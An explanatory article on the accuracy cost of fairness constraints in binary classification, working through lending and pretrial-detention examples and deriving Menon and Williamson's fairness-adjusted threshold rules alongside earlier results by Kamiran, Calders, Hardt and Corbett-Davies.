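# The cost of fairness in classification: Menon and Williamson's analysis and the role of independence

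## The prediction problem and the measures of fairness

The cost of fairness, in machine learning, is the accuracy that a classifier must give up to treat two groups alike. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into yes and no. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to decide whom to interview. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) asked how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness, and what form the most accurate classifiers take. They found that the trade-off depends on how well the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership.

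People often summarize this as the claim that accuracy and fairness can both be at their maximum only if the outcome is statistically independent of the group. The claim is exactly right if fairness means equal acceptance rates and the outcome is perfectly predictable. It can be false for other kinds of fairness or for outcomes that aren't fully predictable.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

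A lender receives applications from two groups of people, group 0 and group 1, and wants to lend to those who will repay. The lender knows some features X of each applicant, such as income, existing debts and postcode. The target Y, which the lender wants to predict, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The protected attribute A is the applicant's group, which decisions should not track. The decision Ŷ is 1 if the lender accepts the applicant and 0 otherwise.

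A group's base rate is the share of its members whose target is positive, here those who would repay. Its selection rate is the share whom the classifier marks positive, here those who get a loan. The two rates can differ, since a cautious lender may accept far fewer people than would repay.

The rest of the analysis runs on two probabilities, both of which belong to a set of features x:

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the target probability

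η̄(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x), the group probability

If 80 of every 100 applicants with a certain income, debt and postcode repay their loans, then η(x) = 0.8 for all of them. If 90 of every 100 belong to group 1, then η̄(x) = 0.9. (The bar is there because Menon and Williamson write the protected attribute as a Y with a bar.)

The group probability matters even if the lender leaves group membership off the form, because the other features can still predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call leaving it off "fairness through unawareness" and reject the approach for this reason. If nine in ten applicants from a postcode belong to group 1, a lender that marks down that postcode is mostly marking down group 1, whether or not anyone intended it. Leaving the attribute out still matters for the mathematics, so the literature distinguishes group-aware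 classifiers, which may take A as an input, from group-blind ones, which may not. When A is among the features, the group probability is always 0 or 1.

### The most accurate rule

Suppose the lender knows η(x) for every x and wants only to make as few mistakes as possible. If it accepts all applicants with features x, its mistakes are the ones who default, a share of 1 − η(x). If it refuses them, its mistakes are the ones who would have repaid, a share of η(x). Accepting is better exactly when 1 − η(x) is smaller than η(x), which means when η(x) is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, accepting, refusing and choosing at random are equally good.

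The lender's choice for one set of features has no effect on its mistakes with any other set, so the better choice at every x gives the fewest mistakes overall. That is the whole proof. Accepting exactly those applicants with η(x) above 1/2 is the optimal classifier, which textbooks call the Bayes-optimal classifier. (The proof depends on the choices being separate, and a fairness constraint ties them together, which is why the most accurate fair classifier takes more work to find.)

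The optimal classifier still makes mistakes. If 80% of the applicants with certain features repay, the lender should accept all of them, and it will be wrong about one in five. Nothing in the features separates the good risks from the bad ones here, so no amount of cleverness with the same features will help. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the resulting floor in one line:

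lowest possible error = average over the population of min(η(X), 1 − η(X))

The floor is zero only if the features completely determine the target, so that η(x) is always 0 or 1, which is not the case for repayment.

Counting mistakes treats a default and a missed customer as equally bad, and few lenders would agree. Say a default loses the lender $900, while turning away a good customer forgoes $100 of profit. Only the proportions matter for the decision, so rescale the two costs to add up to 1: a false positive (accepting someone who defaults) costs c, and a false negative (refusing someone who would have repaid) costs 1 − c. Here c = 0.9. The quantity to minimise is then the cost-sensitive risk:

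(1 − c) · P(Y = 1, Ŷ = 0) + c · P(Y = 0, Ŷ = 1)

Accepting an applicant with features x has an expected cost of c(1 − η(x)), and refusing them has an expected cost of (1 − c)η(x), so accepting has the lower expected cost exactly when η(x) is above c. With c = 0.9, the lender should accept only applicants with a better than 90% chance of repaying. At c = 1/2, the threshold is 1/2 and the risk is half the error rate.

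Correct decisions may also carry costs or gains. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) gives the threshold for this general case as (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁), where c₁₀ is the cost of accepting someone who defaults, c₀₁ is the cost of refusing someone who would repay, and c₁₁ and c₀₀ are the costs of accepting and refusing correctly. With c₁₁ and c₀₀ set to zero, the dollar figures above again give a threshold of 900/1000, or 0.9.

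### Two hundred applicants

The measures of fairness are easiest to compare on one set of numbers. Let each group have 100 applicants, and let some classifier, not necessarily the optimal one, produce these results:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Accepted | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted, and would repay | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted, but would default | 4 | 0 |
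| Refused, but would repay | 14 | 10 |
| Refused, and would default | 26 | 50 |

The table assumes that we know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out.

The classifier makes 18 mistakes in group 0 and 10 in group 1, which is 28 out of 200, an error rate of 14%. Of these, 24 are false negatives (missed customers) and 4 are false positives (bad loans). At c = 0.9 the cost-sensitive risk is (0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 4) / 200 = 0.03, and the 4 bad loans account for more of it than the 24 missed customers.

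Two variables are statistically independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. In the table, the target Y and the protected attribute A are not independent. An applicant picked at random from all 200 has a 60% chance of repaying, but the chance is 70% for an applicant from group 0 and 50% for one from group 1. With a yes-or-no target and two groups, Y and A are independent exactly when the groups have equal base rates.

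### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the decision Ŷ to be independent of A, which means both groups must have the same selection rate.

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In the table the selection rates are 60% and 40%, so demographic parity fails. Exact equality is hard for any real classifier to achieve, and there are two common ways to measure how far a classifier is from it. One is the difference between the selection rates, here 20 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues use this measure, and count a classifier as fair if the difference is at most a tolerance δ. The other is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, here 40/60, or about 0.67.

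The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions. If the lender were much stricter and accepted 6% of one group and 4% of the other, the ratio would still be 0.67 but the difference would shrink to 2 points. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. The same strict lender refuses 94% and 96%, a ratio of 0.98, which looks like near-perfect equality, although the difference is still 2 points.

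The ratio comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under the EEOC's 2024 text, if the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". An employer with the selection rates in the table would need to accept 48 people from group 1 instead of 40 to meet this threshold.

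The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If 60 of 100 applicants are selected from one group and 40 of 100 from another, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Selecting 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 gives the same ratio but is very weak evidence of a real difference. An employer can also justify a procedure that fails the rule by validating it, for example by showing that test scores correlate with job performance.

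The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the federal government's own hiring regulations, has since issued a rule that removes references to the Guidelines, according to its announcement. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would rescind the interpretive portions in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it had issued no final rule when the National Law Review described the plan.

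Computer scientists had borrowed the number 0.8 long before this. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2015 formalisation by Feldman and others, who wrote the legal idea as an inequality using that number. The inequality remains usable as mathematics whatever happens to the regulation, which never governed lending.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is the wrong target, partly because it does not guarantee anything most people would call fair. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the 50 safest applicants from group 0 and 50 random applicants from group 1. On average, only 25 of the 50 accepted from group 1 would repay, and the lender would have arbitrarily rejected another 25 good borrowers. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect prediction. A classifier that made no mistakes on the 200 applicants would accept 70 from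 group 0 and 50 from group 1. That is a 20-point difference again, and a ratio of 0.71, so it would fail the four-fifths test too.

They proposed comparing like with like. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the people whose target is positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

This rate is the true positive rate. In the table it is 56/70 in group 0 and 40/50 in group 1, which is 80% in both, so equal opportunity holds exactly even though the selection rates are 20 points apart. A creditworthy applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group, and group 0 gets more loans because it has more creditworthy applicants.

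Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people whose target is negative, so the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, must also match. Here it does not, because the lender accepts 4 of the 30 defaulters in group 0, about 13%, and none of the 50 in group 1. Anyone who thinks a loan benefits even a borrower who will default will see an advantage for group 0 that equal opportunity does not measure. Formally, equalised odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same value of Y. Acceptance rates may still differ between the groups overall, but only because the groups have different proportions of people who would repay.

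A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. The slogan is therefore false as a general statement, because when the target is perfectly predictable, a classifier can have maximum accuracy and satisfy equalised odds however different the base rates are.

Whether that favours equalised odds depends on how far one trusts Y. Hardt and colleagues say that a perfect prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it matches what actually happened. This is persuasive when the target is loan repayment, but less so when it is an arrest or a manager's rating, because the record may itself contain the bias that the fairness measure is meant to detect. Demographic parity does not use Y, so errors in recording the target cannot distort it.

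### The cost of fairness

Any of these constraints is easy to satisfy if accuracy does not matter. A lender that refuses everybody has equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, all of them zero. It would also be wrong about 120 of the 200 applicants. The useful question is how low the error can go among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint, and the cost of fairness is the gap between that and the best error without it:

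cost of fairness = lowest error under the constraint − lowest error without it

Suppose the features perfectly predicted who would repay. Without a constraint, the lowest error is zero. Under demographic parity, the lender has to close a gap of 20 acceptances between the groups, and each step means refusing someone who would repay or accepting someone who would not. It could refuse 20 good applicants from group 0, accept 20 bad ones from group 1, or do 10 of each. Each option makes 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, so the cost is 10 percentage points. Under equalised odds, the cost is zero. If the lender requires only approximate parity, the cost of demographic parity falls as the tolerance grows. The fairness frontier is the curve that gives the cost for each required level of fairness.

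Both terms in the definition are minimums over every possible classifier, so they depend only on how features, target and group membership occur together in the population. A better algorithm therefore cannot lower the cost. More training data cannot lower it either, because the definition already assumes the lender knows all the probabilities exactly.

A real lender can sometimes make its decisions fairer without losing accuracy, because real classifiers are rarely optimal. The one in the table has an error rate of 14%. If the features were as good as in the last example, the lender could switch to a classifier with exact demographic parity and an error rate of 10%, improving both fairness and accuracy. The lender faces the cost of fairness only when no such improvement remains.

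According to Sharma and colleagues, the cost of fairness depends on the population, the choice of fairness measure and the tolerance. Collecting new features counts as a change of population, and it can raise or lower the cost. A lender with no features could do no better than accept all 200 applicants. It would be wrong about 80 of them, but it would satisfy demographic parity at no cost.

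## 2009 to 2017: the trade-off is observed, then derived for exact fairness

Researchers measured the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for several years before anyone derived it for classifiers in general. Most of the early work came from Eindhoven University of Technology and was called discrimination-aware data mining. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy looked for accurate classifiers whose predictions are independent of a given yes-or-no attribute, a condition known as demographic parity. They were worried about training data that record past discrimination. If a company has favoured men for senior posts, a classifier trained on its hiring records will favour them too.

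Deleting the protected attribute from the data often does little to reduce the gap in selection rates between groups. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With sex among the features, the selection rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Without it, the gap was 16.7 points. On Dutch census data, deleting sex reduced the gap from 35 points to 18, which is still large.

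### Changing the data or the classifier

The Eindhoven group's best-known remedy, "massaging", changes the labels in the training data. Suppose four of five men but only two of five women have a positive label. Massaging turns one man's label negative and one woman's positive, which leaves three positives in each group. It picks the man with a positive label and the woman with a negative label whom an ordinary classifier is least sure about. A new classifier then learns from the altered records.

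Reweighing leaves the labels unchanged and gives some people more influence on the training. In the same ten records, half the people are women and 60% have a positive label, so if sex and label were independent, 30% would be women with a positive label. Only 20% are, so each of them gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. For learning methods that cannot use weights, the group duplicated some records and dropped others to get the same effect.

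Other remedies change the classifier. A decision tree splits people into smaller and smaller sets by testing one feature at a time. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, changed the rule for choosing each test, and also reversed the decisions at some endpoints of the tree. When they compared the methods in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (2013), they found that changing the rule did not reduce the gap much by itself, but reversing decisions at the endpoints could bring it to zero.

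The losses in accuracy were small in percentage points. On the census records, an ordinary decision tree was right 86.05% of the time. Kamiran and Calders resampled the training data, again concentrating on borderline cases, and got a tree that was right 84.3% of the time, with a gap of 3.3 points instead of 16.5. But a rule that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 76% of the time and has perfect demographic parity, so the fairer tree lost nearly a fifth of the ordinary tree's advantage over that rule.

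Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels, which they conceded is debatable if the labels come from a biased process.

### A straight-line trade-off

Kamiran and Calders also worked out the best possible trade-off in the simplest case, where the starting classifier is perfect. Any change to its decisions is then a mistake. In a group of 100 people, changing one decision moves the selection rate by a full point, while in a group of 900 it takes nine changes to do the same. The cheapest way to close a gap is therefore to change decisions only in the smaller group, by accepting more people if its selection rate is the lower one and refusing more if it is the higher one. This gives

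loss of accuracy = smaller group's share of the population × reduction in the gap

For the 200 loan applicants, with equal groups and base rates of 70% and 50%, closing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points, as before. If group 1 were a tenth of the population, the loss would be 2 points. A lender that must also keep the total number of loans fixed has to match every extra acceptance in one group with a refusal in the other. The gap is then multiplied by twice the product of the two groups' shares, which raises the loss in the small-group case from 2 points to 3.6.

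A perfect classifier selects each group at its base rate, so exact parity here lowers accuracy by the smaller group's share times the difference in base rates. The loss is zero only if the base rates are equal, meaning the target is independent of the protected attribute. A formula from 2011 therefore already implied the one case in which the popular summary of Menon and Williamson's result is exact.

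For an imperfect classifier, Kamiran and Calders considered reversing some of its decisions at random within each group. If the classifier is right 86% of the time, reversing 100 decisions makes 86 correct ones wrong and 14 wrong ones correct, a net loss of 72 correct decisions. They therefore multiplied the formula above by 2 × accuracy − 1, here 0.72. This factor uses the classifier's average accuracy, but a classifier can be more reliable when it accepts than when it refuses. For the imperfect classifier in the table of 200 applicants, the formula predicts a loss of 7.2 points. Accepting 20 of the refused applicants in group 1 at random would lower accuracy by about 6.7 points, since one in six of them would have repaid.

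Reversing decisions at random loses more accuracy than necessary if the classifier also produces a score, because the lender can instead start with the applicants it is least sure about. Kamiran and Calders expected the first steps toward parity under this approach to lose almost no accuracy and later steps to lose more and more. Tests with three types of classifier on the census data supported this, and the score-based versions gave considerably better trade-offs than the straight line. Kamiran and Calders left the mathematics of the score-based case to others.

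### Classifiers that select different numbers of people

Such results are hard to compare because the gap between two groups shrinks whenever a classifier selects very few people or nearly everyone. Žliobaitė (2015) illustrated this in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* by training a logistic regression, a standard scoring method, on the census data and moving only its threshold. The gap went to zero as the threshold approached either extreme, although the model ranked people exactly as before.

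She corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate, which occurs if every man ranks above every woman. In her test data, 24.7% of people had a high income, and the gap between men and women was 19.9 points, or 54% of the maximum. A naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) trained without data on sex had a gap of only 10.9 points, but almost all of the apparent improvement came from selecting fewer people. It selected just 14.4%, and at that rate 10.9 points is 51% of the maximum.

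Massaging passes this test. With logistic regression, it cut the gap from 60% of the maximum to 21%, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.5%. The correction makes no difference at exact parity, because a gap of zero is still zero after division. It matters for partial fairness, where a reported reduction in the gap can come mostly from a change in the number of people selected.

### Equal opportunity and the credit data

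The Eindhoven results all concern demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to reduce accuracy less, since it never rules out a perfect classifier, and they expected the loss to shrink as predictions improve.

Their method uses an existing score and doesn't change the training. Suppose a lender wants to accept 80% of the people who would repay. It sets each group's cut-off so that 80% of that group's good borrowers score above it, which usually means a different cut-off for each group. Each target rate from 0 to 100% gives another set of cut-offs, and the lender picks the set that costs it least.

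Equalised odds is harder to achieve because the false positive rates must match as well. If the score is less informative about group 1, accepting 80% of the good borrowers in each group lets in a larger share of defaulters from group 1 than from group 0, and there may be no single cut-off for each group that fixes this. The lender then has to make worse decisions about group 0 on purpose. It can do this by using two cut-offs for group 0, accepting everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding by a weighted coin toss in between.

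Hardt and colleagues proved that a classifier using only a score and the group can match the accuracy and fairness of any fair classifier that uses every feature, provided that the score is the true target probability given all the features, including the group. The simpler classifier copies the original's decisions. For an applicant from group 1 with a target probability of 0.7, it picks at random another member of group 1 with the same probability and copies the original's decision about that person. The features contain no further information about repayment once the target probability is known, so the simpler classifier makes each kind of mistake in each group as often as the original, and is therefore just as accurate and just as fair. The argument also covers demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on the decision, the target and the group.

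They tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. The target was going at least 90 days without paying a debt, on any account, in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid this, and computed the profit under each rule as a share of the maximum:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every group | 99.3% |
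| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule uses a different cut-off for each group, because the same credit score corresponds to different default rates in different groups. Compared with that rule, ignoring race costs the lender less than 1% of its profit, equal opportunity about 7%, and demographic parity about 30%. Equalised odds is expensive because scores predict default better for white borrowers than for other groups, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy.

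These figures measure lost profit, so they can't be compared with the accuracy figures from the census data. They also describe a stylised lender. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because it is common enough to show the differences between the rules. Their lender breaks even at an 18% default rate by this measure, which corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan.

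### Separate thresholds, and the price in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, studied the decision whether to jail defendants before trial. The target is positive if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and the positive decision is to detain. They defined the utility of a rule as the rate of violent crimes prevented minus c times the rate of detentions, where c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Maximising this utility is the same as minimising the cost-sensitive risk with the same c, because the two add up to a constant. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose probability of committing a violent crime if released is above c, whatever their race.

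They proved that under exact demographic parity the best rule has a separate risk threshold for each group. Whatever share of each group the court detains, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members, which means detaining everyone in the group above some level of risk. The thresholds differ if one group contains more high-risk people than the other.

The proof for equal false positive rates requires another step. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk while releasing others from the same group with a 40% risk. On average, nine of the ten would not have committed a violent crime. If the court releases the ten, it can detain fifteen people with a 40% risk without changing the group's false positive rate, because on average nine of them would not have committed a violent crime either. The other six would have, compared with one of the original ten. Any rule that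 detains safer people ahead of riskier ones in the same group can be improved by such a swap, so the best rule must again be a threshold for each group.

Both proofs assume that the features reveal the defendant's group and that risk varies continuously, with no cluster of people at exactly the same level. The resulting classifiers use group membership. Kamiran and Calders had wanted to avoid using the protected attribute when making decisions, partly because of the legal risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly worry that a court using separate thresholds could release a black defendant and jail an equally risky white one. They expect American judges would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

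To estimate the cost, they used records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants. "Low risk" in the table means the unconstrained rule would have released the person.

| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
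|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, the court would detain 300. Under demographic parity, about 51 of those 300 would be detained in place of 51 riskier people. The increases in crime are relative to the unconstrained rule, so 9% means 109 violent crimes for every 100 under that rule. The last row depends heavily on which factors one accepts as legitimate grounds for different treatment. If every feature counts as legitimate, the constraint has no effect.

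The unconstrained rule, however, would detain black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% versus 18%). Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

### Fairness criteria that conflict with each other

Two theorems from 2016 often come up in the same discussions, but they concern whether different fairness criteria can hold together, not how much accuracy is lost by imposing one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied calibrated risk scores, for which people with the same score have the same chance of a positive target in either group. They proved that such a score cannot also have equal averages in both groups among people with positive targets and equal averages among people with negative targets, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Alexandra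 Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions.

The conflict arises because the same error rates, applied to different base rates, lead to different repayment rates among the people accepted. Suppose a lender satisfies equalised odds with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the base rates are again 70% and 50%. Out of 100 applicants in group 0, it accepts 56 who would repay and 3 who would default, so 95% of those accepted repay. Out of 100 applicants in group 1, it accepts 40 who would repay and 5 who would default, so 89% of those accepted repay.

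This explains how both sides could be right in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to be labelled risky. Yet the scores were close to calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 61% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

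The theorems rule out certain combinations of criteria at any level of accuracy, but they do not measure how much a single criterion reduces accuracy. Fairness can also reduce accuracy when those criteria do not conflict. With perfect prediction, the criteria in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem are compatible, but demographic parity still reduces accuracy if the base rates differ.

Demographic parity can have a cost even when both groups have the same base rate, meaning that the target is independent of the protected attribute. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end, and applying a single threshold still meant detaining a larger share of that group. For example, suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk, while half of the other group has a 5% risk and half has a 35% risk. Both groups average 20%, but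 a threshold of 30% means detaining nobody from the first group and half of the second. Equalizing the detention rates would mean departing from the best rule, which is the single threshold.

### What was still missing

Most of these derivations require exact fairness, whereas the four-fifths rule and most practical standards allow some difference between groups. Kamiran and Calders's straight line covers partial reductions, but only for perfect classifiers or random reversals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted that separate thresholds remain optimal if the false positive rates may differ by a fixed amount, but they did not say where to set the thresholds or how fast the cost falls as the permitted difference grows.

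Researchers also had no general account of which populations have a high cost of fairness. The cost of demographic parity depends only on base rates and group sizes when prediction is perfect. With imperfect prediction, two populations that match on both can still have different costs, and the estimates from Broward County and the credit data can't be used to predict the cost elsewhere. Menon and Williamson's analysis addressed both problems, using each person's target probability and group probability.

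## 2017 to 2018: the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) derived the most accurate classifier for any required level of fairness, partial or exact. The preprint dates from May 2017, and they presented the conference version in February 2018. Both versions begin by treating unfairness as a prediction problem. If a lender selects applicants from different groups at different rates, its decisions reveal something about each applicant's group, and the more they reveal, the less fair the lender is.

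### Guessing the group from the decision

Suppose someone sees only the lender's decisions and guesses that every accepted applicant belongs to group 1 and every refused applicant to group 0. With the group labels swapped, the lender from the table of 200 applicants accepts 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. The guesses are then wrong about the 40% of group 0 who got a loan and the 40% of group 1 who did not. The average of these two error rates, called the balanced error, is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing by coin toss.

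If s₀ and s₁ are the selection rates, the guesses are wrong about a share s₀ of group 0 and a share 1 − s₁ of group 1, so the balanced error is (s₀ + 1 − s₁)/2. Rearranging gives Menon and Williamson's Lemma 2:

s₁ − s₀ = 1 − 2 × balanced error

Keeping group 1's lead to 10 percentage points is therefore the same as keeping the balanced error at 45% or more. (The preprint and the conference version subtract the rates in opposite orders, and one inequality in the preprint's lemma points the wrong way. The identity itself is right.)

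Lemma 1 covers the ratio of the selection rates. Suppose s₀ must be at least τ times s₁, with τ = 0.8 for the four-fifths rule. Then

s₀ ≥ τs₁

s₀ + τ(1 − s₁) ≥ τ

Dividing by 1 + τ and writing c̄ for 1/(1 + τ) gives

c̄ · s₀ + (1 − c̄)(1 − s₁) ≥ 1 − c̄

The left side is a cost-sensitive risk for guessing the group that weights both groups equally, whatever their size. At τ = 0.8, c̄ is about 0.56 and the risk must be at least 0.44. The lender with rates of 40% and 60% has a risk of 0.40, so it fails the constraint. Raising group 0's rate to 48% brings the risk to 0.44 and the ratio of the rates to 48/60, or 0.8.

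The unequal weights in Lemma 1 matter because the plain balanced error, which Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015 as a test for unequal selection rates, can miss extreme cases. If a lender accepts 2% of group 1 and nobody from group 0, the ratio of the rates is zero, yet the balanced error is 49%, almost as bad as a coin toss. With the unequal weights, the risk is just under 0.44 and the lender correctly fails the test.

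Both lemmas protect only group 0. If a lender accepts 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, the balanced error is 90%, which passes any lower limit. Menon and Williamson therefore require that the opposite guess, that accepted applicants belong to group 0, also does badly. This works well for the difference in acceptance rates, because a balanced error between 45% and 55% keeps that difference within 10 points in either direction.

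For the ratio, reversing the guess doesn't quite reproduce the four-fifths rule, because it means comparing refusal rates instead of acceptance rates. A lender that accepts 6% of group 0 and 1% of group 1 refuses 94% and 99%, which are close enough to pass at τ = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule the lender would fail, because 1% is less than four-fifths of 6%. Applying Lemma 1 twice, with the groups swapped the second time, avoids the problem.

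### Deriving the rule

The lender now has two risks of the same kind. It wants a low risk when its decisions serve as predictions of repayment, and a high risk when they serve as guesses about the group. Menon and Williamson combine them by minimising

risk on the target (with cost c) − λ × risk on the attribute (with cost c̄)

where λ says how much the lender cares about fairness relative to accuracy. A fairness constraint ties all the lender's decisions together, as the first section noted. Fixing λ unties them, because it puts a price on each decision's contribution to the gap, and the lender can again consider one set of features at a time.

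Take all applicants with features x. By the expected costs in the first section, accepting instead of refusing them changes the risk on the target by

c(1 − η(x)) − (1 − c)η(x) = c − η(x)

The same algebra with the group probability shows that accepting changes the risk on the attribute by c̄ − η̄(x). The combined objective changes by (c − η(x)) − λ(c̄ − η̄(x)), and the lender should accept whenever this is negative, which means whenever

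η(x) − c − λ(η̄(x) − c̄) > 0

The optimal fair classifier for demographic parity is the ordinary rule with a threshold that depends on the applicant. The lender compares the target probability with c + λ(η̄(x) − c̄) instead of c. This threshold is higher for people who probably belong to group 1.

Let c and c̄ both be 0.5 and let λ be 0.2. For an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of belonging to group 1, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.58, so the lender refuses. For an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying and a 10% chance of belonging to group 1, the threshold is 0.42, so the lender accepts. Without the correction, the threshold would be 0.5 for both, and the lender would accept the first applicant and refuse the second. The correction moves the threshold by at most 0.1, so the lender still accepts everyone above 0.6 and refuses everyone below 0.4.

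If the lender may use the protected attribute, the group probability is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to two thresholds, 0.4 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1, with λ equal to the difference between them. These are the separate thresholds that Corbett-Davies and colleagues had derived for exact parity.

For the difference in selection rates, c̄ should equal group 1's share of the population, because the risks in the formula weight each person equally, while the balanced error weights each group equally. If group 1 were a tenth of the population, c̄ would be 0.1 and the thresholds at λ = 0.2 would be 0.48 and 0.68. Most of the adjustment falls on the smaller group, as in Kamiran and Calders's formula.

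λ can also be negative. It has to be if group 0 is the one with the higher selection rate, as in the original table.

### Ties

A lender usually starts from a required level of fairness rather than a value of λ. Menon and Williamson show that when there are finitely many possible sets of features, every achievable level has some λ for which the two problems have the same optimal value. The lender can find this λ by trying different values. However, some applicants may sit exactly on the threshold, where the formula is zero and does not determine the decision.

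With a perfectly predictable target, this happens as soon as the constraint matters. Suppose two groups of 100 have base rates of 70% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, so that λ is negative, and c and c̄ are still 0.5. Between λ = 0 and λ = −1, the thresholds move but stay between 0 and 1, so no decision changes, because everyone's target probability is 0 or 1. Beyond −1, the lender accepts all of group 1 and nobody from group 0. At exactly −1, the formula is zero for the 70 good applicants in group 0 and the 50 bad ones in group 1. Parity requires changing the decisions for 20 of these 120 people, as in the first section, but the formula doesn't determine which 20, because every choice reduces accuracy equally.

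Corbett-Davies and colleagues had assumed that such ties do not occur. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that when ties are possible, the optimal group-aware rule still uses one threshold per group, but the lender may need to decide at random for people exactly at their group's threshold.

Alabdulmohsin's example can be described with 120 loan applicants. Sixty are certain to default, half of them in each group. Forty have an even chance of repaying, all in group 1. The other twenty are certain to repay, all in group 0. The lender should accept those twenty, who make up 40% of group 0, so parity requires it to accept 28 of the 70 people in group 1. Choosing them from the forty with an even chance doesn't reduce its expected accuracy, so it should accept each of the forty with probability 0.7. (Alabdulmohsin gives the probability as one half,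 but the numbers in the example require 0.7.) No deterministic rule achieves parity here at the same accuracy.

### Equal opportunity

Lemmas 1 and 2 hold for any population, so they also hold for the people who would repay. Restricting the attribute risk to them turns demographic parity into equal opportunity. The rule then uses a different group probability, η̄₁(x), which is the chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1 given that they would repay. If π is the share of the whole population who would repay, the lender should accept when

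η(x) × [1 − (λ/π)(η̄₁(x) − c̄)] − c > 0

Under equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the target probability instead of adding to it. Accepting an applicant affects equal opportunity only if the applicant would repay, which happens with probability η(x). The correction therefore applies in full to someone who is certain to repay, by half to someone with an even chance, and not at all to someone who is certain to default.

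Suppose the attribute is an input, c and c̄ are both 0.5, and λ/π is 0.2. The brackets then equal 1.1 for group 0 and 0.9 for group 1. The lender should accept applicants in group 0 when their target probability is above 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45, and applicants in group 1 when it is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

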